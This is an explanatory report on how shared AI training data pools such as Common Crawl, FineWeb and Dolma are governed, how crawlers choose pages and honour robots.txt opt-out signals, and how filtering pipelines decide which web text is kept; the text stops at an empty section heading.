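# Who decides the content of shared AI training data

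## What shared training data pools are and who controls them

Training data is the text, images, sound and video that an AI model learns from. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take most of their text from the public web. Much of it reaches them through a nonprofit that archives web pages, research groups that clean the archive and publish the result, and firms and volunteers who label data or judge a model's answers. A shared pool is a body of training data that several organisations contribute to, process or draw on. Its steward is whoever maintains it and can change its contents. Because many developers copy from the same few pools, a steward's decision to keep or remove a kind of text can affect models the steward did not help build.

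Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text from a large general corpus. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the phase in which a language model masters basics such as syntax and vocabulary. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using smaller and more deliberately chosen material, such as sample instructions paired with good responses, and ratings that record which response people preferred. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* makes the same division, listing web documents, code, images, audio and video under pretraining, and instruction examples and human-preference data under post-training. Pretraining needs a very large amount of data. *Common Corpus* (2025) puts the training corpus of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words),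 and those of the publicly documented models current in 2025 at 14 to 36 trillion.

### Why organisations share data

The oldest reason for sharing training data is cost. Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur whose earlier company Google had bought, founded the web archive Common Crawl in 2007 for researchers who lacked the means to crawl the web (fetch pages automatically and in bulk) themselves. Cleaning the pages is also expensive, and a team can avoid that work by reusing a corpus someone else has cleaned. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French models, gives this as part of the reason for choosing the open corpus TxT360 for its English data. TxT360's builders had already searched 99 Common Crawl snapshots for near-identical documents, a step that removed 80% of the material and left 4.83 trillion tokens.

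Reproducibility is a second motive. If outsiders can download a corpus, or rebuild it from a published recipe, they can audit it and test how changing it affects a model. In June 2024 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, brought together 30 people who build or study open datasets. The resulting paper, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), sorts corpora into three tiers. The lowest requires only a published recipe, the middle adds a free download, and the highest adds licences that let anyone reuse and modify the contents. People often confuse the upper two. According to the paper, many believe the corpus Dolma is openly licensed because its compilers attached an open licence to the collection, but that licence does not cover the documents inside.

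Publishing a training corpus can reduce or increase a developer's legal risk. Baack and colleagues argue that a transparent corpus, which many people can check, lowers the risk for small developers who could not afford a lawsuit. But publishing a corpus also shows rights holders exactly what it contains. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that the Pile, an earlier open corpus from EleutherAI, was subject to copyright takedown notices, and the Inria report counts more than fifty lawsuits against AI developers. The added risk seems to outweigh the protection. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk by Stefan Baack and Kasia Odrozek, Odrozek says that sharing large pretraining datasets, once common, is "now rare", and blames legal risk and competitive secrecy.

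### The kinds of pool

A web archive stores pages more or less as a crawler found them. Common Crawl is the main example. It publishes a crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month, holds over 10 petabytes in total, and lets anyone download the data for free. It has about 18 staff, but its influence is out of proportion to its size. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, calls it arguably a "foundational building block" of language-model development.

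Few developers train on the raw archive. A derived open corpus is text that someone has extracted from the archive, filtered and published. One example is FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024.

In a consortium dataset, organisations agree to put data into a common project. In March 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced one such project, the Nemotron Coalition, whose eight founding members include Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral and NVIDIA build the base model. Members add data, tests and expertise, mainly for post-training, and continue to develop their own products. The announcement is vague about quantities and obligations. Members "may contribute" data, and the most specific promise is a set of evaluation data from Cursor, a maker of coding software. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA said that the first model in the resulting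 family, Nemotron 4 Super, would be released in early 2027 and built partly with the coalition's data.

Data trusts and cooperatives are organized around the people or communities whose data they manage. In a data trust, trustees manage data for named beneficiaries and owe them duties, while the members of a cooperative govern the data themselves. The Mozilla Data Collective is closer to a cooperative. Odrozek describes it as a platform where each provider chooses who may use its data, for what purpose and on what terms.

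Some pools hold judgements about data, such as labels and ratings. One is CommonLID, which Common Crawl, EleutherAI, Johns Hopkins University and the industry body MLCommons released in early 2026. Volunteers and other contributors marked the language of more than 350,000 lines of web text for it. CommonLID is meant to test software that recognises languages. Corpus builders use such software to decide which pages to keep, so CommonLID matters to chatbots even though they are not trained on it directly.

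### How much the leading laboratories share

Frontier laboratories, the developers of the most capable models, have published nothing to indicate that they share a training set. The best evidence comes from the summaries of training data that the European Union's AI Act requires from developers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text from Common Crawl, other public datasets, material from partners, private datasets from third parties, pages from OpenAI's own crawler, user data, synthetic data and examples that OpenAI and its vendors made. It mentions no pool shared with a rival, but it cannot rule out every exchange because the third parties that supplied private datasets are unnamed.

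OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do cooperate, but on safety rather than shared training data. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the three had been working together for several weeks. None of them was a founding member of NVIDIA's coalition. Each runs its own crawler, as Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, and outsiders do not know how those crawlers select pages.

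The laboratories draw on the same public sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl and specialised datasets from platforms such as GitHub. OpenAI's summary also names Common Crawl. Outsiders cannot calculate how far the resulting corpora overlap. AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reviewed the summaries it could find when enforcement began in August 2026. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl but not the version they used, and that none identifies the particular websites it crawled. According to AIAL, Google's summary for its Gemma 4 model gives broad sectors such as education and government where the form asks for the names of large datasets. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker now counts 80 summaries and another 46 models that, in AIAL's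 view, should have one but do not.

Copying is easy to trace among developers who publish their methods. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model whose English web text comes from TxT360, the same corpus that the Gaperon team chose. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish model whose developers started from the Turkish part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb, and applied a second quality filter. Developers also copy filtering rules when they use different documents. For French, the Gaperon team took another open collection, discarded its quality scores, recalculated them by FineWeb's method and adapted FineWeb's filters to French. Hugging Face's engineers therefore set much of the standard for a French corpus that they did not compile.

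A team that starts from a filtered corpus can remove more text, but it must go back to the archive to recover what an earlier team threw away. *AICC* (2025) shows that even the choice of tool for extracting text from web pages, which seems clerical, can make a large difference. After identical filtering, two corpora built with different extraction tools contained 372 billion and 317 billion tokens.

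### Content norms and three kinds of control

A content norm is a rule or working standard about what a pool includes, removes or marks. Some norms are written policies, such as a promise to honour website owners' requests. Others exist only as settings in software. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for instance, describes a pipeline that keeps only documents a language detector confidently classifies as English or Chinese. In practice, that setting is a decision about whose writing the model is trained on, though no one may have debated it in those terms.

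Control over such norms takes three forms, often held by different people. The first is formal authority to decide. At Common Crawl, a board chaired by Elbaz and an executive director, Rich Skrenta, hold this authority. Many open projects have nothing comparable. Baack and colleagues observe that volunteers often set a project's direction and standards without a formal process, and that many projects lack a legal entity that could be held accountable for the result. Governments have mostly left web archives alone as well. *Europe's AI runs on web data it does not control* (Masanès, 2026) presents a declaration by 24 organisations that want public authorities to treat the crawling, storage and indexing of the web as public infrastructure. The signatories complain that Europe spends heavily on computing power for AI but neither governs nor funds the web data that AI depends on.

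Whoever supplies the code, the threshold or the money that settles a case has practical control. Formal and practical control partly overlap at Common Crawl, because the Elbaz Family Foundation is its main funder. Amazon hosts the data for free. In labelling work, different people hold the two kinds of control. Annotators rank a model's answers, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a project manager or the client who ordered the labels often chooses which values to favour. For example, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the contractor Surge AI, listed sites for gig workers to use and sites to avoid while they helped to improve Claude's answers. Orr argues that disclosure laws miss such decisions, because a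 list of a dataset's contents does not explain why anyone chose them.

Influence by refusal is the power to withhold data. Website owners exercise it mainly through robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that crawlers are asked to avoid, which can be the whole site. *The Common Pile* points to a sharp rise in sites blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023, as owners learned what the crawlers were for. Common Crawl added an opt-out registry in 2025, which it is still refining, according to Skrenta (2026) in *Q2 2026 Update*. A block against one crawler can also affect data that another crawler collected. OpenAI says that when it processes public web datasets, it looks for blocks against its own crawler and applies those it finds. This power is very uneven. A large platform can withhold millions of posts and then sell access to them, as Reddit did with Google. The people who wrote the posts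 usually cannot withhold them, because the site's operator controls robots.txt.

Several parties can each keep the same page out of a model's training data. Suppose a woman describes the side effects of a contraceptive, in slang, on a small health forum. The forum's operator could block crawlers with a robots.txt rule or a login page. Common Crawl's staff could miss the post, since their crawler favours pages closely linked to the core of the web. If the page is archived, the builders of a derived corpus decide next. Their extraction tool might discard the post as page clutter, and their language detector might score the slang too low to count as English. The compilers of a blocklist of adult sites, like the one *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, could have listed the forum by mistake, and whoever wrote a keyword list of the kind used for AICC could have included one of her words for a body part.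 The corpus builders' rules against repetition might remove a thread full of quoted replies. If they keep only the most recently crawled version of a duplicate, as the Olmo 3 team does, they might drop her original in favour of a copy on another site. A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their likeness to examples someone chose as good, might mark the post down for its style. In that case, the people who chose the examples and set the cut-off would be responsible for excluding it. Finally, the model's developer could run its own filters, as JoyAI's does with a classifier for sensitive content, and remove the post for its subject. If the post passes all of these, it enters pretraining as perhaps a few hundred tokens among trillions.

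## How web pages are collected or refused

A crawler has to fetch a page before anyone can filter it, label it or train on it. Whether Common Crawl fetched the post about contraceptive side effects depended on how its software ranks websites and on whether the forum's operator had refused its crawler. Other teams can replace a bad filter, but Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) note in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

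### Who runs Common Crawl

For much of its history, Common Crawl had one employee, and its founder, Elbaz, paid for everything. It had only three employees when Baack interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024).

Common Crawl's board and executive director formally set policy, but an engineer made one of the most consequential choices, about how the crawler finds and ranks pages. Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl found new pages mainly through lists of addresses donated by other organisations, notably the search engine blekko. As the donations dwindled, an engineer who joined in 2016 automated the search for new pages and adopted the link-based ranking that the crawler still uses. Outsiders can comment on a public mailing list, and since December 2024 Common Crawl has also invited speakers of languages other than English to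 suggest sites through the code-sharing platform GitHub. Neither channel gives outsiders a vote, and Baack urged the organisation to make its governance more open and inclusive.

The archive's main rule on content is to curate as little as possible. The director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech needs it to be in the archive, so whoever uses the archive should do the filtering. Spam is an exception, and staff step in by hand when the crawler gets stuck in a network of junk pages. They also limit the size of each crawl, partly to maintain quality, which they judge by a page's rank rather than its content. The director expected a crawl ten times larger to reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk.

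It is hard to say how far today's models depend on the archive. The often-quoted figure of 64% refers to the 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 that were known to have used it. The figure is a minimum, because some developers disclosed too little for their models to be classified. Paris and his co-authors, who work for Common Crawl, wrote in July 2026 that the archive is the foundation of most open and commercial pretraining datasets, but they offer no new count. The developers' own summaries are better evidence of current use. Most name Common Crawl, but they don't include the share of the corpus that came from it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3 in 2020.

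Developers also keep using Common Crawl out of habit. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version partly because leaving it out would have made comparisons with earlier models unreliable.

### How the crawler chooses pages

Common Crawl keeps a database of addresses it knows about, some 25 billion of them in August 2023. Each monthly crawl fetches only a few billion. The software chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone following links from other sites would reach a given site. For a site v, the score is

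H(v) = Σ 1/d(u,v)

where the sum runs over all other sites u, and d(u,v) is the number of links on the shortest path from u to v. A site with no path to v adds nothing.

If three sites link directly to a hospital's website and six more are two links away, the hospital scores 3 × 1 + 6 × ½ = 6. A patients' forum with one site linking directly and two sites two links away scores 1 + 2 × ½ = 2. If a newspaper then links to the forum, and 1,000 sites that previously had no path to the forum link to the newspaper, the forum's score rises to 2 + 1 + 1,000 × ½ = 503. One link from a prominent site can therefore raise a score more than hundreds of links from obscure sites, even though the formula gives all sites at the same distance equal weight. Google's PageRank, by contrast, gives more weight to links from important sites. The engineer preferred harmonic centrality because it seemed to resist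 spam better.

A site's score affects whether the crawler visits and how many pages it takes. The software adds points for pages it has not fetched recently, then moves the cut-off until the list reaches the size limit. The engineer estimates that earlier crawls had already captured about half of the pages in each crawl.

Paris and colleagues found a similar split between stable and changing material in the crawls of 2020 to 2025. They measured how much any two crawls overlap and how fast the number of distinct addresses grows over a series of crawls. The two measurements implied different rates of turnover and coverage, which would not happen if every site had the same chance of inclusion. The results fit better with a permanent core of well-linked sites, which almost any reasonable policy would capture, surrounded by a shell of sites that come and go. The settings staff choose, such as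 the number of pages allowed per site, mostly affect the shell, which would probably include a small health forum.

### What a ranking by links misses

Baack argues that the ranking under-samples "digitally marginalized communities", groups whose sites attract few links from the rest of the web. If people share a site's address only on Facebook, which blocks Common Crawl, the crawler may never find the site. The crawler may also miss pages in languages other than English, because it runs from the United States and a site that offers several languages may serve it the English version.

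Baack infers this from how the crawler works and did not count the missing pages. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), a paper on choosing training data by centrality, gives a similar warning about regions and languages with fewer links, also without measuring the effect. The closest thing to a measurement is a simulation from Common Crawl, reported in Ostendorff's *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). The simulated crawler could fetch only a tenth of the pages in a sample of three million documents. It reached 223 top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .uk or .ke) when it took sites in order of harmonic centrality, and 422 when it took them in random order.

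Top-level domains are a crude proxy for communities, since a minority-language site may well end in .com. The simulation may also understate the loss, because it used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched and so left out sites that the ranking had excluded entirely. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a recent crawl with the million most visited websites and found a broadly similar mix of languages and topics. This suggests that the crawl reflects the popular web reasonably well, but a list of popular sites is a poor measure of how well it covers obscure ones. The evidence supports Baack's claim that the ranking narrows the geographic range of the archive, but does not show which communities lose most.

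The ranking also misses pages that AI developers would want. Ostendorff scored the sample with ten classifiers of the kind developers use to select text. Choosing sites by centrality gathered 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing them at random. Choosing them with perfect knowledge of each site's quality would have gathered four to eight times as many. Ostendorff estimates that in one crawl from 2024, the crawler had the addresses of 58 million high-scoring pages that it did not fetch. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones. Many of the missing pages are on national and regional news sites and in scholarly repositories, and sites ending in .uk account for 23% of the total.

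Ostendorff's remedy is to fetch about three pages from each site, score them, and then fetch more from the sites with high scores. In simulation, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling every site to the same depth. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, go further and use a classifier to choose each page the crawler fetches. Their crawler fetched only 21% as many pages as a link-guided crawl, yet models trained on the results performed equally well. Developers often discard over 90% of what a crawler collects, so the potential savings are large for both developers and website owners.

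Either method would make the archive's contents depend on the classifier's scores, and classifiers differ even in which languages they rate highly. One that Ostendorff tested gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while another favoured English. Ostendorff warns that using such scores to steer a crawl could reduce the share of languages and regions that a classifier rates poorly. The benefit does not seem worth that loss in an archive that linguists and historians also use. Developers can later run a new classifier only on the pages that were stored, which would exclude any the crawler had skipped because of an old classifier's scores.

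### How robots.txt works

The robots.txt file, in use since 1994, sits at a fixed address on a site. Each group of rules begins with a "User-agent" line that names a crawler, or an asterisk for all crawlers, and continues with "Disallow" and "Allow" lines that give paths on the site. To keep Common Crawl out entirely, an operator writes `User-agent: CCBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`. If two rules fit the same page, the one with the longer path applies. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may assume that they can fetch everything. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the file on only 55.6% of the million most visited sites.

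Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, but studies that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Operators who want to enforce a refusal can use a paywall or block a crawler's network addresses, two of the active measures that Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) list in *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*. Many operators instead state their objections in their terms of service, which crawlers do not process as instructions. One audit found that robots.txt restricted about 5% of the text in C4, a corpus that Google derived from Common Crawl in 2019, while terms of service restricted 45%.

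Even when crawlers obey it, robots.txt is a clumsy way to refuse AI training, because the site's operator has to name crawlers instead of uses. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (*Is Misinformation More Open?*, 2025) compiled a list of 63 AI-related crawler names, and the most restrictive news site in their study refused 54 of them. An operator who names crawlers one by one must keep adding new ones, and one who refuses OpenAI's crawler but forgets Common Crawl's may still supply text to developers who use Common Crawl's archive.

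### A shared signal against AI training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group called AI Preferences almost two years ago to let websites state how others may use their content. Its vocabulary draft defines the uses. In the September 2026 version, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, distinguish three:

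- **AI training** means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- **AI use** means feeding content to such a model as input when the user did not supply it directly, as when a chatbot looks up a web page.
- **Search** means selecting content and directing people to its original location, and excludes writing summaries of it.

A site can allow or disallow each use. If it does neither, its preference is "unknown", and the draft lets the recipient decide what to do. When statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. The draft does not require anyone to follow a preference, and the group has not reached consensus on the definitions.

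Under these definitions, training a quality classifier would not count as AI training, because a classifier is not a generative model. Archiving a page would not count either. A site's owner could therefore refuse AI training and still find the site's text in a shared pool such as Common Crawl. The refusal would work only if later developers saw and respected it.

Whether they see a site's preference depends partly on the group's attachment draft, which specifies how to attach a preference to content. A site could state its preference in robots.txt or in the header that its server sends with each page. *Initiative profile*, a catalogue entry on the working group, reproduces an example of such a header, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Common Crawl's raw files preserve the whole server response, so they would include this header, but a team that downloads a derived plain-text corpus would probably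 never see it.

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a separate and simpler proposal. The operator writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, quotes the draft's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
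Allow: /press-kit/
```

This refuses AI training on everything except the site's press kit. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support the signal. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI promised support "in the coming months". Anthropic had already begun adding support for it. Meta has made no commitment.

Kelley's proposal has no official standing. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that anyone can submit an individual draft, that the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year, and that the working group had adopted two other drafts but had not yet considered this one. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that the signal could become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides, if the largest AI and search companies read it and website operators start to write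 it. It also has the practical advantage that many existing crawlers could read it without having to support a new format.

That forecast is plausible, because operators have little reason to publish a signal that no large company reads. But the companies would not settle everything, because Kelley's draft takes its definition of AI training from the vocabulary draft, so the working group can still influence what a refusal covers. The signal's omissions are a larger problem. Cooper points out that it offers no way to allow search and refuse training in the same terms, even though its backers include the two companies that dominate web search. It also doesn't cover the use of pages as input to a chatbot's answers, which is now a major concern for publishers.

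Publishers' representatives have objected both to how the opt-out signal was adopted and to what it does. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, called joint adoption before the IETF's review "the antithesis" of a standards process. Springer also reads the draft as permitting training unless a site opts out. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or data bought from other scrapers. Bannister's objection is the more serious one for shared pools, because a company could get around a signal that binds only its own crawler by using the shared archive.

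### Who refuses and what remains

Refusals are much more common among some kinds of site than others. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a running survey by the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites it checked blocked Common Crawl's crawler, more than blocked any other crawler on the list. Among the million most visited sites, 9.5% blocked it in 2025. The table shows Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results from the same year for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. The ratings of news outlets come from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

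| Group of websites | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Million most visited | 10.6% |
| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets with mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets with low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral news outlets | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning news outlets | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning news outlets | 4.1% |

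Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar divide. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023, the month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. The two studies are not fully independent, because both use Media Bias/Fact Check to decide which outlets are accurate.

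Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured the political leaning of about 15,000 websites without those ratings, by looking at whether registered Democrats or registered Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. Sites with a balanced audience refused GPTBot 18.5% of the time, compared with 7.3% for strongly left-skewed sites and 7.0% for strongly right-skewed ones. The large gap between left and right in the table disappears on this measure, but the gap between the centre and both edges remains. That second gap is recent. In September 2022, balanced and skewed sites refused Common Crawl's crawler at almost the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%.

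The effect of these refusals on the text that models learn from is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared portions of FineWeb from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, presumably counting only sites with a known political leaning. The paper's discussion section compares the years before and after 2023 and gives much larger increases, 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, without reconciling them with the smaller figures. The smaller figures are safer to use, but they do not prove that blocking caused the change, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that it did. Most of the blocking began in 2023, and sites also opened, closed and changed how much they published between 2020 and 2025.

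General quality has held up better than news. The share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Common Crawl also cites a 2025 paper that found respecting robots.txt refusals barely reduced models' general knowledge. Neither result rules out a political shift, since a model could learn chemistry equally well from a corpus whose news had become more partisan.

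Some publishers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, admit OpenAI's crawlers but refuse those of its competitors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to licensing agreements. In those cases, a developer with a contract keeps access to professional journalism that teams relying on the shared archive lose.

When a site blocks Common Crawl, the block mainly affects new crawls, because a new robots.txt rule does not remove copies already in the archive. By August 2025, sites had barred Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the tokens FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, took from crawls before 2024. Publishers such as the New York Times have separately pressed Common Crawl to delete the archived copies of their pages.

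## How filters decide which text is kept

Common Crawl leaves judgements about content to users of its archive. The teams that turn the archive into training corpora discard most of what they download, using a pipeline of programs that each remove some text and pass on the rest. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built a three-trillion-token English corpus this way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu.

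The table shows roughly how much the main steps remove, and it includes two other corpora. The first is C4, for which *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts with and without a word blocklist. The second comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training text. The shares cannot be added together because the teams used different units and measured at different points.

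| Step | Corpus | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language detection (English only) | Dolma | 61.7% of bytes |
| General rules about a page's form | Dolma | 15.2% of characters |
| Rule that paragraphs must end in punctuation | Dolma | 22.7% of characters |
| Word blocklist | C4 | about 8% of documents |
| Toxicity classifiers | Dolma | 5.5% to 7.3% of text |
| Repeated web addresses | Dolma | 53.2% of documents |
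| Near-duplicates within each crawl | FineWeb | about 44% of tokens |
| Classifier for educational value | FineWeb-Edu | over 90% of tokens |
| Classifier for general quality | DataComp-LM | about 90% of documents |

### Language, form and repetition

Early in filtering, a small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English. The builders choose the minimum score for keeping a page, which was 0.5 for Dolma and 0.65 for FineWeb. A page that scored 0.6, perhaps because its author mixes English with Spanish, would pass Dolma's language filter but fail FineWeb's.

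Rules about form filter pages by features such as length and repetition. Both Dolma and FineWeb use rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model. Both teams also tested the rules from C4, which delete lines without closing punctuation and drop pages containing a curly bracket (a sign of computer code). The FineWeb team found that the punctuation rule improved test scores more than any other C4 rule but removed about 30% of all tokens. They judged this excessive and wrote three narrower rules. Under these rules, FineWeb drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

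The team found these numbers by experiment. It compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl on more than 50 statistics and set cut-offs where pages from the worse version were more common. That produced 16 candidate rules. The team then trained small models on text filtered by each rule and kept the three that raised test scores most. Together, these three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

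Pipelines also remove duplicates, because the web is full of mirrored and templated pages and earlier research had linked repetition to weaker models. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash, which condenses the five-word sequences in each document into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight. The program treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. If two documents have a proportion s of their five-word sequences in common, each number matches with probability s, so the chance that the program pairs them is

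1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 77% for documents that are three-quarters alike and about 5% for documents that are half alike. The program keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster of duplicates.

Hugging Face first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, which cut up to 90% of the text from the oldest ones. When it tested one crawl from 2013, the 10% it had kept was worse training material than the 90% it had removed, with more advertisements and meaningless lists of keywords. Presumably, pages that people keep online for years appear in many crawls, so a strict rule against repetition is more likely to remove them. Hugging Face therefore removed duplicates only within each crawl.

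### The word list and the toxicity classifier

C4's builders discarded any page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". The list, which carries the name of the stock-photo company Shutterstock, consists mainly of sexual vocabulary. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran it on samples of Common Crawl and found that "sex", "porn" and "nude" were among the five words it matched most often. The filter ignores context, so a listed word removes a sex-education page just as it removes a pornographic one. Whoever compiled the list chose the words, and Google engineers decided that one match was enough to remove a page.

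Dolma's builders instead trained two small classifiers, one for hate speech and one for sexually explicit or otherwise "not safe for work" text, on public online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google unit, had released the comments for a competition in 2017. The classifiers score each sentence from 0 to 1, and the pipeline deletes sentences that score above a cut-off. The labels reflect the views of the people who marked the comments, but the Allen Institute's staff chose the cut-off.

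Soldaini and colleagues tried two cut-offs for filtering toxic language out of Dolma. A cut-off of 0.0004 would have removed even slightly suspect sentences, 29% to 35% of the text, while 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on tests, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter setting would have left too little text to reach its target of two to three trillion tokens. The various filters removed mostly different text, so their losses added up. Dolma therefore kept more toxic language largely because the team had not downloaded enough raw text to filter more strictly. The team planned to start later versions with more raw text and use stricter filters.

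### The quality classifiers

Early quality classifiers kept web text that resembled sources researchers already respected. OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web data by its similarity to Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Ziems and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers trained on Wikipedia and an open copy of WebText tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Soldaini and colleagues call the selection criteria of such filters "inherently ideological" and object to the term "quality filter". They apply the same criticism to the rules for their own dataset, Dolma.

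FineWeb-Edu relies on ratings from a language model. Hugging Face's staff wrote a prompt asking Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They listed criteria in the prompt and had the model add points as a page met them. They also told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because they did not want it to favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of scientific papers.

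Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate it, using 410,000 of the ratings for training and the other 50,000 for testing. The classifier scored 82% on F1, which combines the share of educational pages it found with the share of its picks that were right. Llama's ratings determined which pages counted as educational, so the score measures how well the classifier copies Llama, not whether a teacher would agree with either.

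The classifier's scores are rounded to whole numbers, and FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score 3 or higher. That leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus derived from FineWeb, notes that a cut-off of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between results on tests of knowledge and reasoning and results on other tests. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Developers still use it. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu.

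The DataComp-LM classifier learned from a more unusual set of good examples. Its makers combined 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training AI assistants, with questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each paired with its highest-voted answer. Reddit users therefore influence this filter too, through their votes on answers rather than the links they share. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that training on these examples makes the classifier prefer text written as questions and answers over the prose of encyclopedias and books.

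DataComp-LM scores documents with a classifier and keeps the top-scoring tenth, so whether a page is kept depends on the other pages in the pool. *The Common Pile v0.1* used an adapted version of the same classifier with a very low cut-off, just to remove noise.

Small differences in a text or a threshold can decide whether the text is kept. Suppose the forum post about contraceptive side effects passes the language detector and has 40 lines. If only four end in punctuation, the share is 10% and FineWeb's rule removes the post. If five do, the share is 12.5% and the post is kept. If FineWeb-Edu's classifier then gives it 2.4, the score rounds to 2 and the post is excluded. Adding a paragraph on how the hormones work might raise the score to 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the post would be included. In Dolma, a sentence about bleeding that scored 0.02 for explicit content would be kept under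 the cut-off of 0.4 but removed under the stricter one of 0.0004. C4's list would have removed the whole post if it contained the word "sex".

### What the filters remove

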